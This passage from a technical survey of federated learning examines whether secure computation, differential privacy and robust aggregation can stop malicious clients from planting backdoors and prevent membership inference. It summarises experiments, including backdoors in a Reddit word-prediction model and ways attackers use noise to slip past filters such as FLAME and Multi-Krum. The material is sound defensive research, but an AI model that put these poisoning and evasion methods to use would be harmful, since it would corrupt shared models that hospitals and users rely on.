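Two or more servers can also run the defence using secure multi-party computation, which keeps the intermediate results hidden. Each client splits its update into random-looking shares, one per server. If numbers wrap around at 100, for example, a client might split 20 into 57 and 63, since their sum, 120, wraps to 20. Each server can add its shares on its own, but multiplying hidden numbers requires the servers to exchange messages, so defences with many multiplications need a lot of communication.

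Nguyen and colleagues designed FLAME with this use in mind and built two-party protocols for it. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning With Backdoor Resilience*, a bachelor's thesis (Yordanov, 2025), presents a newer version that also detects a server that alters its shares. The shares carry authentication codes, so privacy holds as long as one server is honest, even if the other departs from the protocol.

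Yordanov compared a private version, which hides every intermediate result, with a "leaky" one, which reveals each update's length and the cosine similarity between every pair of updates.

| Clients | Weights | Private version | Leaky version | Time comparing angles (private) | Data sent (private) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 6.4 s | 6.0 s | 1.5 s | 0.4 GB |
| 30 | 100,000 | 24.3 s | 23.4 s | 14.8 s | 3.1 GB |
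| 50 | 100,000 | 55.0 s | 53.1 s | 41.1 s | 8.3 GB |
| 10 | 300,000 | 19.4 s | 18.5 s | 5.0 s | 1.1 GB |

The leaky version saves very little time, and it still has to compute the cosines in secret before revealing them. In the private version, that step takes about a quarter of the time with 10 clients and most of it with 30 or 50. With 50 clients, revealing the results saves less than two seconds out of 55. But it also lets a server that controls a single client submit the direction for a patient's record and learn its cosine with every other update. Yordanov warns about this kind of collusion and concludes that the saving isn't worth the loss of security. That could change if someone found a more efficient way to compare angles, since the remaining steps send much less data in the leaky version.

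The number of client pairs rises from 1,225 with 50 clients to almost 500,000 with 1,000. At the rate in these tests, comparing the angles for 1,000 clients and 100,000 weights would take about four and a half hours and generate more than three terabytes of traffic. The method therefore suits a small group of clients, such as a consortium of hospitals, much better than a large network of phones.

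Real deployments would probably be slower. Yordanov ran all the parties on one laptop with a simulated connection of 10 gigabits per second and a delay of one millisecond. The times leave out local training and all of the preparatory phase except noise generation. Protocols of this kind do much of their time-consuming work in that phase. He also replaced FLAME's clustering algorithm with a simpler one and changed how it generates noise, without testing whether the result still stops backdoors.

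FLiPD, by Chandran and colleagues, compares two updates by their Hamming distance, the number of positions at which their binary forms differ. This takes far less communication than computing a cosine. The two servers never learn which updates the filter rejected, or how many. Each server adds its own noise to the result, so neither can remove all the noise. But unlike Yordanov's version, FLiPD requires both servers to follow the protocol.

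All these designs depend on finding servers that won't collude. Fan and colleagues consider this realistic because separate organisations can bind themselves by contract and submit to audits. Lycklama and colleagues are more sceptical, reporting from conversations with companies that organisations have struggled to set up such arrangements, even with an outside non-profit as the second party. A consortium of hospitals may find this easier than a technology company, since its members are already separate organisations with reasons to watch one another.

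### Sums over small groups

When secure aggregation runs separately in small groups of clients, smaller groups make a bad update easier to locate but hide each client's update less. Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues describe schemes that assign clients to groups at random, so that attackers can't choose which honest clients they are grouped with. The server compares the groups' sums and discards or limits unusual ones.

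Grouping also reduces the number of attackers that a robust rule can withstand. Suppose 100 clients form ten groups of ten and the server takes the median of the group averages. Five attackers, each in a different group, can affect half of the averages. If the server instead took the median of the 100 individual updates, a majority would still be honest with 49 attackers.

The server could narrow the search for an attacker by repeating the sums with new groups. If there is one attacker and its group stands out, the first grouping leaves ten suspects, and a second random grouping leaves fewer than two on average. But the extra sums expose honest clients, because each new grouping of the same 100 updates gives the server up to nine new equations. Eleven groupings can be enough to solve for every update. Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues note that a scheme with repeated grouping increases traffic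 and reveals some information about the updates.

### Enforcing a rule does not improve it

A correct protocol for checking hidden updates gives the same result as the server would get by reading them, apart from rounding, so an update that passes a rule when visible also passes when hidden. In the earlier example with ten weights, Krum selects the attacker's update because it lies closest to the others. A version of Krum that works on secret shares computes the same distances and selects the same update.

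Lycklama and colleagues found in tests that their own length bound stopped attacks from a single client in a single round, which are the easiest to carry out. But a client that took part in every round could slowly insert a backdoor on rare inputs. The backdoor's success rate reached 50% after 75 rounds on handwritten digits and after 500 on photographs. Training on mislabelled data also worked, so the attacker didn't need to break the protocol. Even a proof that the client had run the training software correctly wouldn't have shown that the labels were false.

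Encryption also doesn't correct a rule's mistakes about honest clients, and it can make them harder to notice. If FLiPD's filter rejects a hospital's updates in every round because its patients are unusual, neither the servers nor the hospital will know. The same secrecy protects an attacker, because the consortium can't tell whose updates the filter rejects. RoFL identifies a client whose update exceeds the length limit, but an attacker can avoid being identified by staying within the limit.

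A valid proof does not make the sum of the updates more private. RoFL, ByzSecAgg and ByzSFL all reveal an exact sum of the accepted updates (a weighted sum in ByzSFL), and an attacker can still search it for signs that a particular record was in the training data.

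## Can differential privacy stop both attacks?

Differential privacy hides the traces of individual records in the sum by adding random noise, and the clipping it requires also limits malicious clients. To protect whole clients, the server usually does the following in each round:

1. It clips every update to a length of at most $S$.
2. It adds up the clipped updates, then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma S$ to every weight.
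3. It divides the result by the number of clients, $m$, and adds it to the global model.

After clipping, one client can move the average by at most $S/m$. The noise on each weight has a standard deviation of $\sigma S/m$, which at $\sigma = 1$ equals the largest change a client can make. This makes it hard for an observer to detect a client's contribution and for an attacker to steer the model.

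In the one-parameter example with ten clients, $S = 2$ and $\sigma = 1$, the attacker can move the average by 0.2 each round, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. After one round, noise alone could easily produce a shift as large as the attacker's. After ten rounds, the attacker's shifts add up to 2.0, while the noise partly cancels and its standard deviation grows only to 0.63. The value of $\varepsilon$ therefore has to cover all training rounds.

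The noise does less damage when many clients take part. In a model with a million weights, the noise vector typically has length $1{,}000\,\sigma S/m$. At $\sigma = 1$, that is 100 times the clipping bound with ten clients and a tenth of the bound with 10,000.

### One bound for both attacks

Client-level differential privacy limits how much the trained model can depend on any one client. The limit applies to attackers as well as honest hospitals because the server clips every update it receives.

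Let $p_0$ be the probability that training produces some outcome when all the clients are honest. The outcome might be a model that labels a striped car as a bird. If an attacker replaces one honest client, the definition of differential privacy with $\delta = 0$ allows the probability to rise to at most $e^{\varepsilon}p_0$. Replacing a second client multiplies the limit by $e^{\varepsilon}$ again. With $k$ malicious clients, the probability is at most

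$$p_k \le e^{k\varepsilon}\,p_0$$

Researchers call this property group privacy. If $\delta$ is not zero, the limit rises by $\delta\,(e^{k\varepsilon}-1)/(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$. Some papers define $\varepsilon$ for adding or removing a client instead of replacing one, so each replacement counts as two changes and the exponent doubles.

Suppose the outcome has a 1% chance under honest training and $\varepsilon = 3$. One malicious client can raise that chance to at most about 20%. For two, the formula gives 403%, which exceeds 100% and so sets no limit. Holding 100 malicious clients to the same twentyfold increase would require an $\varepsilon$ of 0.03.

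Membership inference targets one client at a time, so $k = 1$. At $\varepsilon = 3$ and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attacker's true-positive rate can be at most about 2%. Stopping a backdoor requires limiting the combined influence of all the attackers, so a value of $\varepsilon$ that protects each client's privacy reasonably well may guarantee nothing against a backdoor planted by a handful of attackers.

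The bound is also weaker for backdoors on rare inputs, because $p_0$ may not be small. If no honest client has pictures like the attackers', an honestly trained model might give those pictures the attackers' label 10% of the time by chance. Under the bound, two attackers could then raise that to 74% even at $\varepsilon = 1$.

### Certified predictions

Most guarantees for robust aggregation concern average performance on ordinary inputs, which a backdoor barely affects. Group privacy applies to any outcome, including the model's answer to a single input. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) used it to certify individual predictions.

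Training with noise gives a slightly different model each time. For a given input, let $F_A$ be the average confidence in the most likely class over many such models, and $F_B$ the average confidence in the runner-up. With $\delta = 0$, $k$ malicious clients can lower $F_A$ to no less than $e^{-k\varepsilon}F_A$ and raise $F_B$ to no more than $e^{k\varepsilon}F_B$. The prediction can't change as long as the first number stays above the second, which is true when

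$$k < K = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\ln\frac{F_A}{F_B}$$

If the confidences are 0.95 and 0.05, $K$ is 2.9 at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, so the prediction is certified against two malicious clients. At $\varepsilon = 3$, $K$ is 0.5 and the prediction isn't certified against even one. Lowering $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 would raise $K$ to 14.7 if the confidences stayed the same, but the extra noise makes the model less confident. If the confidences changed to 0.58 and 0.42, $K$ would be only 1.6. A moderate amount of noise therefore gives the best certificate.

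A second theorem limits how far attackers can reduce the loss on their own backdoor examples, and this limit always tightens as $\varepsilon$ falls. Ignoring $\delta$, cutting that loss by a factor of $\tau$ takes at least $\ln\tau/\varepsilon$ malicious clients. At $\varepsilon = 0.63$, a tenfold cut would take at least four.

Both results hold for every attack, including model replacement and attacks not yet invented. No filter in the earlier experiments had such a guarantee. But the certificates cover few attackers. In the main tests, 200 clients trained a model to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. The certificates covered the most attackers at $\varepsilon \approx 0.63$, where the model was still 97% accurate. Even there, no test image was certified against more than about four malicious clients, and most were certified against fewer. On photographs of aeroplanes and birds, the best $\varepsilon$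 was only about 0.15. Non-IID data further reduced the number of attackers covered, because it made the model less accurate.

The certificates also apply to the average prediction of many models, and Xie and colleagues trained 1,000 models to estimate it. They acknowledge that the privacy loss adds up because each model uses the clients' data again. At $\varepsilon = 0.63$ for each model, the total would be 630. An operator who released a single model would keep the privacy guarantee but would have no reliable estimate of the confidences the certificate needs.

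### Backdoors in experiments

Noise may stop real attacks even where the proofs no longer guarantee protection. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2020) tested this on handwritten digits from EMNIST, using 2,400 clients with 100 images each. The server drew 1% of the clients per round for 300 rounds, and one client in every round was malicious. The attacker turned the bottom-right pixel of its images white and labelled them "0".

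In the local version, each client clipped each record's gradient and added noise during its own training, which gives record-level privacy. The central version followed the three steps above, which gives client-level privacy. The two values of $\varepsilon$ therefore measure different things. For comparison, the researchers also tested the clipping and weak noise used by Sun and colleagues.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Main-task accuracy |
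|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 92% |
| Norm clipping at 5 | 37% | about 90% |
| Norm clipping at 3 | 7% | about 90% |
| Clipping at 5 with weak noise | 16% | about 90% |
| Local privacy, $\varepsilon = 3$ | 10% | 62% |
| Local privacy, $\varepsilon = 7.5$ | 47% | 82% |
| Central privacy, $\varepsilon = 3$ | 6% | 78% |
| Central privacy, $\varepsilon = 8$ | 38% | 83% |

Naseri and colleagues conclude that differential privacy defends against backdoors better than clipping or weak noise. This holds when the clipping bound is 5, except at the larger values of $\varepsilon$, where both kinds of privacy did worse than clipping. With a bound of 3, clipping alone did almost as well as central privacy at $\varepsilon = 3$ and left the model about 12 points more accurate, so an operator who cared only about this backdoor would have no reason to add the noise.

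On CIFAR-10 photographs, where the attacker wanted red cars classified as cats, central differential privacy at $\varepsilon = 2.8$ reduced the attack's success rate from 90% to 8%. Clipping reduced it to 26% and weak noise to 14%. Main-task accuracy was 78% with central differential privacy, compared with 84% under attack without a defence.

The defence was much weaker in the test that most resembled real keyboard prediction. More than 51,000 Reddit users trained a word-prediction model, and the attacker tried to make it complete three sentences about London with chosen endings. Central differential privacy at $\varepsilon = 1.2$ reduced the attack's success rates from around 80% to between 39% and 50%.

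This result seems to contradict the group-privacy bound, probably because the experiment did not meet the bound's conditions. At $\varepsilon = 1.2$, one attacker can raise the success rate by a factor of at most 3.3, so honest training would already have had to produce the attacker's word more than 10% of the time. But the experiment had an attacker in every round, while the usual calculation of $\varepsilon$ assumes that the server picks each client rarely and at random. If the attackers were different clients, $k$ was far above one. A small published $\varepsilon$ may therefore mean little when an attacker can take part more often than the calculation assumes.

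Noise can also reduce attack success more than the bound guarantees. In another EMNIST test, 100 clients took part in every round and ten were malicious. At $\varepsilon = 3$, the bound allows an increase by a factor of $e^{30}$, but central privacy reduced the attack's success rate from 67% to 20%. It also reduced main-task accuracy from 98% to 82%. The test covered only one attack, which added a pixel pattern and did not adapt to the noise.

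### When attackers skip the noise

Local differential privacy relies on each client to clip and add noise, and an attacker who controls a device can skip both steps. Doing so removes the protection against backdoors, but honest clients keep their own privacy because it comes from the noise they add themselves.

In experiments by Naseri and colleagues, the backdoor worked better on all four datasets when the attackers skipped the noise and only honest clients added it. The researchers suggest that differential privacy restricts how much honest clients can learn from their data, which gives an unrestricted client more influence. With 30 attackers among 100 EMNIST clients, main-task accuracy also fell from 96% to 76%. When the attackers followed the protocol, the backdoor's success rate fell from 97% to 35%.

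Attackers who do add noise can benefit in another way, because the noise makes their updates look like honest clients' updates. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both adding and skipping noise against six filters. The table shows the attack success rate on handwritten digits when six of the 30 clients in each round were malicious and honest clients used local record-level privacy.

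| Filter | Attackers skip the noise | Attackers add the noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 97% |
| DeepSight | 11% | 96% |
| FLAME | 11% | 69% |
| Multi-Krum | 100% | 77% |
| MESAS | 100% | 80% |
| FreqFed | 100% | 12% |
| FLShield | 92% | 82% |

FLAME kept only 2% of the malicious updates without noise, but 37% of those with noise. DeepSight, which looks for differences in how the clients' models behave, accepted every noisy update, honest or malicious. By contrast, Multi-Krum favored malicious updates without noise, keeping 98% of them but only 42% of the updates from honest clients, which added noise to protect their data. This is probably because noise pushes honest updates away from one another, while noise-free updates stay close together.

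Neither choice works against every filter, so an attacker who doesn't know the server's defence takes a risk. But Li and colleagues report that malicious clients can avoid the dilemma by coordinating, with an average success rate of 90% against the six filters on images and text. This makes it doubtful that local noise and a filter will strengthen each other. It doesn't refute the certificates for client-level privacy, which assume that a trusted server clips the updates and adds the noise. Xie and colleagues also give a certificate for record-level privacy, but it requires malicious clients to follow the training protocol. It also counts poisoned records instead of clients, so one client with 100 poisoned records counts as $k = 100$.

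### Why strong local privacy amplifies manipulation

Local privacy has a deeper weakness, which Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, showed with a method called randomised response. Suppose each of $n$ clients has a value $x_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$, and the server wants the average. To protect its value, a client sends the true one with probability $(1+\varepsilon)/2$ and the opposite one otherwise. Its message is then $\varepsilon x_i$ on average, so the server has to divide by $\varepsilon$ to recover the right scale:

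$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{y_i}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $y_i$ is client $i$'s message. The division magnifies malicious messages too. An attacker who changes $m$ messages from $-1$ to $+1$ moves the estimate by $2m/(\varepsilon n)$. With 1,000 clients, ten attackers and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the estimate moves by 0.2. It would move by about 0.02 if the attackers only lied about their values and then followed the protocol.

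The server can't recognise the malicious messages, because $+1$ is a valid message that any honest client might send. Cheu and colleagues proved that in every protocol where each client sends one message without further interaction, $m$ attackers can shift an average by an amount of order $m/(\varepsilon n)$. The same result applies to averages of gradients, which federated training uses. Attackers can therefore make the average useless if they make up a share of clients of order $\varepsilon$. They can do more damage to estimates of how often people type each word in a dictionary of $d$ words, where the shift is of order $m\sqrt{d}/(\varepsilon n)$.

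The amplification is serious when $\varepsilon$ is well below 1. Experiments with local privacy in federated learning use much larger values, at which a message still depends strongly on the data and the server amplifies it less. In those experiments, attackers gain more from skipping the noise, or from using it to hide malicious updates, than from the amplification.

### Central noise without a trusted server

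Cheu and colleagues recommend checking that each device runs the right software, or using cryptography to get the effect of central noise without a trusted server. Central noise avoids the amplification because the server never has to recover a weak signal from each message. However, the simple form of central noise requires clients to trust the server, which could run FedMIA on their separate updates.

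Secure aggregation can avoid this problem, because each client can add a small share of the noise before masking its update. Suppose 100 clients need total noise with a standard deviation of 2. Each adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, and because the variances add, the total has a standard deviation of 2. A share of 0.2 would be far too small to protect an individual update if the server could read it, but the server receives only the sum.

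If ten clients leave out their shares, the total falls only to 1.9, and honest clients can add slightly more noise in advance to compensate. The protection fails if the server controls nearly all the clients. Zheng and Li warn in *CMI* that a server could create fake clients and select them in the same round as its target, leaving only one small share of noise on the target's update.

Malicious clients could still ignore the clipping bound unless proofs like those in RoFL enforced it. With such proofs, clients would get the privacy of central noise and an enforced limit on each attacker's update, but the proofs would add computation and the noise would reduce the model's accuracy.

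### Membership inference under noise

Differential privacy was designed to limit membership inference, and it does so in experiments. Naseri and colleagues repeated the attacks of Nasr and colleagues with four clients. The table shows an active attack by a client and an attack by the server, which isolates its target and uses gradient ascent. Random guessing is right 50% of the time.

| Data | Measure | No defence | Local, $\varepsilon = 8.6$ | Central, $\varepsilon = 5.8$ |
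|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Client's attack | 75% | 55% | 52% |
| | Server's attack | 91% | 53% | Not tested |
| | Model accuracy | 82% | 68% | 69% |
| Shopping records | Client's attack | 68% | 54% | 55% |
| | Server's attack | 82% | 62% | Not tested |
| | Model accuracy | 84% | 65% | 70% |
| Texas hospital records | Client's attack | 66% | 58% | 52% |
| | Server's attack | 71% | 59% | Not tested |
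| | Model accuracy | 56% | 48% | 45% |

Norm clipping alone reduced the success of the client's membership-inference attack on CIFAR-100 only from 75% to 74%. Privacy therefore required noise as well, although clipping had been enough against one of the backdoors. This protection lowered model accuracy by 8 to 19 percentage points. There are no results for central differential privacy against an attack by the server, because it requires the server to be trusted.

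The measured protection is far stronger than the guarantee, which at $\varepsilon = 5.8$ would allow an attack that is right 99.7% of the time. The gap may mean that the worst case is rare or that a better attack exists. Average accuracy can't show whether a few unusual records remained easy to identify.

Differential privacy did not stop property inference, in which the attacker looks for a general feature of a client's data instead of one record. In this test, clients trained a model to recognise gender in photographs, and the attacker tried to infer the race of the people in another client's pictures. Record-level privacy at $\varepsilon = 10.7$ made no significant difference, as expected, because many records share the feature. Client-level privacy should hide the feature, but with only ten clients, the noise needed damaged the model's accuracy too much. At $\varepsilon = 4.7$, the model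 was only 57% accurate on a task with two possible answers. At $\varepsilon = 8.1$, its accuracy recovered to 83%, but the attack's score fell only from 87% to 85%.

Non-IID data can defeat record-level privacy in a similar way. Zheng and Li trained with 100 clients and let a malicious server send altered models to its target in 16 of 100 rounds. Local noise protected the target when the data were IID, though it reduced the model's accuracy considerably. It gave much less protection when each client had data from only half the classes, because the server could still rule out records from the others. The guarantee still holds in this case, because it covers individual records and not which classes a client has. It was also weak, with $\varepsilon$ set to 5 or 10 for each round, which could add up to 80 or 160 over the 16 rounds.

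Zheng and Li propose that clients randomly relabel some of their examples with classes they don't have. In their tests, this brought the attack's accuracy close to that of random guessing and kept the model usable. But mislabeling data to protect privacy is much like poisoning it, so this defense could make honest clients harder to tell from attackers.

### How much does a large ε protect?

In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a public test in which outside teams attacked federated models trained on genetic data. De Carvalho Bertoli (2026), a participant, analyses the results in *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning*. Four clients trained models to predict the colour of soybean seed coats from 125,767 gene variants. The attacker played a malicious server that could query each client's model and was colluding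 with one client. For each of 73 records, the attacker had to identify which client, if any, had trained on it.

His attack trained seven different membership classifiers on the models' outputs, then trained another classifier to combine their predictions with the loss on the record. Guessing would be right about 26% of the time.

| Privacy level | His attack | Best of the seven other attacks |
|---|---|---|
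| No differential privacy | 53% | 30% |
| $\varepsilon = 200$ | 38% | 29% |
| $\varepsilon = 10$ | 25% | 27% |

At $\varepsilon = 200$, the attack got 28 of the 73 records right, compared with about 19 for guessing. Its lead over the best rival attack was not statistically significant. At $\varepsilon = 10$, no attack clearly beat guessing.

For the colluding client, whose members were known, de Carvalho Bertoli also measured the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of at most 1%, which allowed one false alarm among the 103 non-members. Without differential privacy, a simpler attack based on the loss identified 12 of the 13 members and the combined attack identified six. At $\varepsilon = 200$, the simpler attack found none but the combined attack still found four, so testing only the simpler attack would have made $\varepsilon = 200$ look safe. Both attacks found none at $\varepsilon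 = 10$, but with only 13 members the underlying true-positive rate could still be as high as about 20%.

The formal guarantee is too weak to explain any of this protection. At $\varepsilon = 200$, it allows probabilities to change by a factor of about $10^{87}$. Even at $\varepsilon = 10$, the factor is 22,000, which permits a true-positive rate of 100% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The private models also used a different kind of normalisation and a different training algorithm from the unprotected ones, so the drop between no privacy and $\varepsilon = 200$ may not come from the noise alone. The comparison between $\varepsilon = 200$ and $\varepsilon = 10$ doesn't have this problem.

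The models in the challenge trained for 100 passes through each client's data, which encourages memorisation and helps the attacker. De Carvalho Bertoli therefore simulated 50 rounds of more typical federated training to measure how much the noise reduced accuracy. The model reached about 93% accuracy without privacy, between 80% and 85% at $\varepsilon = 200$, and between 16% and 47% at $\varepsilon = 10$, on a task with four possible answers. In this four-client system, some members were still identifiable at $\varepsilon = 200$. Lowering $\varepsilon$ to 10 hid them, but the model then barely learned its task. The simulation split the data evenly among the clients, and he expects non-IID data to reduce accuracy further.

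## Do proofs show that privacy and robustness must conflict?

Only a proof can show what every possible algorithm must give up, because an experiment tests only particular defences against particular attacks. In the known proofs, the answer depends on whether clients trust the server. If they do, a private algorithm is often also robust, and researchers can often turn a robust algorithm into a private one. If they don't, combining the two properties adds an error that neither causes alone.

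### With a trusted server, each property helps the other

Privacy and robustness both require that a few inputs can't change the output much. A differentially private algorithm must behave almost the same when one record changes, and a robust one must stay accurate when an attacker corrupts a small share of the records. When the server is trusted, it sees all the data and has to protect only what it publishes.

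Georgiev and Hopkins (2022) proved in *Privacy Induces Robustness* that private algorithms are automatically robust if they very rarely fail. Suppose an $\varepsilon$-differentially private algorithm (with $\delta = 0$) gives a bad answer with probability $\beta$ on clean data. By group privacy, $k$ corrupted records can raise that probability to at most $e^{k\varepsilon}\beta$. The algorithm therefore stays reliable as long as $k$ is well below $\ln(1/\beta)/\varepsilon$.

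This requires an extremely small $\beta$. At $\varepsilon = 1$, an algorithm that fails 1% of the time has no guarantee against five corrupted records. To withstand 100 corrupted records out of 10,000, it would have to fail less than once in $10^{43}$ runs. Repeating the algorithm and combining the answers doesn't help, because each run weakens the privacy guarantee. The theorem also needs a tiny $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a typical $\delta$ of $10^{-5}$, it covers only about a dozen corrupted records, however large the dataset.

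Some algorithms do fail this rarely. One method for estimating the mean of a $d$-dimensional normal distribution needs at most about twice as many records to lower its failure probability to $e^{-d}$. But the method takes exponential time, and Georgiev and Hopkins give evidence that fast algorithms need more data. Any fast private algorithm that rarely fails is also a fast robust algorithm, so a problem that is hard for fast robust algorithms is also hard for fast private algorithms that rarely fail.

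The median shows how the connection works in the other direction. Suppose nine people report the values 1 to 9, so the median is 5. Moving the median to 6 requires changing one record, and moving it to 7 requires changing two. The exponential mechanism, a standard tool that Georgiev and Hopkins also use, can pick an answer at random, with each answer's probability falling by a factor of $e^{\varepsilon/2}$ for every record that must change to reach it. At $\varepsilon = 2$, it picks 6 about 37% as often as 5, and 7 about 14% as often.

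This method is private because changing one record changes each count by at most one. It is accurate because answers far from the median would require changing many records, which makes them unlikely to be chosen. The method fails for the mean because changing a single record can give the mean any value, so all wrong answers are equally likely.

*Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (2022) proves that, for a class of well-behaved problems, optimal robust estimators can be converted into comparable private ones. *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (2023) shows that, when estimating a single number from $n$ records, the lowest achievable error with privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ is of the same order as the lowest achievable error when an attacker corrupts about $\ln(n)/\varepsilon$ records. For 10,000 records and $\varepsilon = 1$, that is about nine records, ignoring constants.

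Robustness alone doesn't guarantee privacy, and *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) gives two reasons. Privacy has to hold for every possible dataset, whereas a robustness guarantee assumes that the honest data follow some distribution. Privacy also has to limit the influence of ordinary records, not just outliers. Krum, for example, has a robustness guarantee but publishes one client's update in full.

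### With a curious server, the noise comes first

A trusted server can discard outliers from the exact data and then add noise once. A client that doesn't trust the server has to add noise before sending anything, so the server must look for outliers among noisy values.

In the running example, nine honest clients send 0 and the attacker sends 20. A trusted server can take the median, 0, and add a little noise. If each honest client instead adds its own noise with a standard deviation of 10, the nine messages will typically range from about −15 to 15, and a value of 20 hardly stands out. In the master's thesis *Privacy Robustness Trade-Off Analysis in Decentralised Federated learning*, Palanciyan (2025) found this effect in simulations of federated learning without a server. Noise and masking made detectors miss more attackers and raise more false alarms.

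*On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) proves that every algorithm loses some accuracy in the following setting. There are $n$ clients, of which $f < n/2$ are malicious. Each client has $m$ records, and the model has $d$ weights. The server is honest-but-curious, and everything an honest client sends over the whole of training must satisfy record-level $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy.

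Let $\varrho$ be the amount by which the trained model's average loss on the honest clients' data exceeds the lowest possible loss. In the worst case, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, $\varrho$ is at least

$$\frac{d}{nm^2\varepsilon^2} + \frac{f}{nm^2\varepsilon^2} + \frac{fG^2}{n}$$

$G$ measures how non-IID the data are. The squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the mean honest gradient, averaged over the honest clients, is at most $G^2$.

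The first term is the error from requiring privacy alone, and it remains when there are no attackers. The third is the error from requiring robustness alone, which arises because the server can't distinguish an attacker from an honest client with unusual data. The second is the extra error from requiring both. The table shows how changes to the system affect each term.

| Term | Twice as many clients, same share malicious | Twice as many records per client | $\varepsilon$ halved |
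|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy: $d/(nm^2\varepsilon^2)$ | Halves | Falls to a quarter | Quadruples |
| Both together: $f/(nm^2\varepsilon^2)$ | No change | Falls to a quarter | Quadruples |
| Robustness: $fG^2/n$ | No change | No change | No change |

With more records, each one has less effect on its client's average gradient, so the client can add less noise. More clients also reduce the effect of the noise, because independent noise partly cancels in the average. Neither helps with non-IID data, so the third term can dominate when each client has a large dataset.

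The ratio of the second term to the first is $f/d$. With ten attackers and a million weights, combining privacy with robustness adds an extra error on the order of a hundred-thousandth of the error from privacy alone. The conflict is therefore real but can be very small for a large model. Local noise still causes a large error, because the first term grows with the size of the model.

The proof of the second term relies on the server being unable to identify the honest clients. In the proof, the model has one weight. One client has an unknown dataset $D$, the datasets of $f$ others contain only −1s, and those of the remaining $n-f-1$ contain only +1s. Any group of $n-f$ clients might be the honest ones, so a robust algorithm's output has to be close to the average of every such group.

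Allouah and colleagues show that this answer is then also an estimate of the average of $D$, with a squared error of at most about $(n-f)/(f+1)$ times $\varrho$. But differential privacy prevents anyone from estimating that average with a squared error much below $1/(\varepsilon^2m^2)$. So $\varrho$ must be at least about $(f+1)/(n-f)$ times $1/(\varepsilon^2m^2)$.

The full theorem applies only when $\varepsilon$ is at most $1/\big(4\sqrt{2n\ln(m+1)}\big)$. For ten hospitals with 1,000 records each, this limit is about 0.02, far below the values in most experiments. The restriction comes from the first term, but the proof of the second allows any $\varepsilon$ below 1. Allouah and colleagues say that another proof technique would remove the restriction but give a slightly weaker bound. The formula is therefore useful for comparing the terms, but not for predicting a particular system's accuracy.

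The theorem also implies little about backdoors, because a backdoor may barely change $\varrho$, which is an average over the honest clients' data. The theorem of Georgiev and Hopkins is more useful here, since a "good answer" can mean a model without a certain backdoor, but it applies only when there are few attackers.

### An algorithm that matches the lower bound

Allouah and colleagues also designed an algorithm, SAFE-DSHB, whose error matches the lower bound up to a logarithmic factor. Each round has five steps:

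1. Each client draws a random batch of its records, clips the gradient for each record to a fixed length and averages the results.
2. It adds Gaussian noise to every weight of this average to get a noisy gradient $\tilde{g}_t$.
3. It combines the noisy gradient with its previous message, $v_{t-1}$, and sends $v_t = \beta_t v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_t)\tilde{g}_t$, where $\beta_t$ is a number between 0 and 1. This technique is called momentum.
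4. The server considers every possible group of $n-f$ clients. For each group, it finds the direction in which the messages vary most and measures their variance in that direction. It chooses the group with the smallest result and averages that group's messages.
5. It uses this average to update the model.

Momentum reduces noise because the noise differs from round to round while the useful part of the gradient changes slowly. If $\beta_t$ stays at 0.9, the noise in a client's message settles at about 23% of the noise in a single gradient. Momentum doesn't weaken privacy, because the client only reuses values that already contain noise.

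The rule in step 4 is called smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging, or SMEA, because the variance in the most variable direction is the largest eigenvalue of the messages' covariance matrix. It handles local noise much better than the median does, at least in theory. Suppose each client adds independent noise with variance 1 to each of 10,000 weights. The variances total 10,000, but the noise has a variance of 1 in any single direction. Known guarantees for the median and trimmed mean depend on the total, while SMEA's depends on the variance in the most variable direction.

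When a model has more weights than there are clients, the measured variance in that direction is larger by a factor of order $1 + d/(n-f)$. The first term of the formula already covers this increase. For the median, the guarantee multiplies the second term by $d$, so its ratio to the first becomes $f$ instead of $f/d$. With ten attackers and a million weights, the extra error rises from a hundred-thousandth of the error due to privacy to ten times that error. The median may do better in practice than its guarantee.

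SMEA is too slow for large systems because it has to compare too many groups, about 17 trillion when ten of 100 clients are malicious. The proof that SAFE-DSHB matches the lower bound also assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't have. For non-convex losses, Allouah and colleagues bound only how small the gradient becomes. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) continues the search for guarantees of both privacy and robustness.

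### Why an earlier analysis was more pessimistic

Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, had concluded that combining the standard methods was impractical for large models. They started from the condition behind Krum's guarantee, which requires the honest gradients to lie close together compared with the length of the true gradient $g$. After local noise, the condition becomes

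$$\frac{\sqrt{V + 8d\,C^2\ln(1.25/\delta)/(\varepsilon^2 b^2)}}{\lVert g\rVert} \le k$$

Here $V$ is the variance of the honest gradients before noise is added, $C$ is the largest permitted gradient length, and $b$ is the number of records in a client's batch. The limit $k$ depends on the aggregation rule and the number of malicious clients, and $\varepsilon$ applies to a single round.

The noise's contribution is proportional to $\sqrt{d}/b$. The condition can therefore hold only if clients' batch sizes grow with $\sqrt{d}$ or the share of malicious clients shrinks as the model grows. For ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25.6 million weights, Guerraoui and colleagues calculated that each client would need more than 5,000 records per batch.

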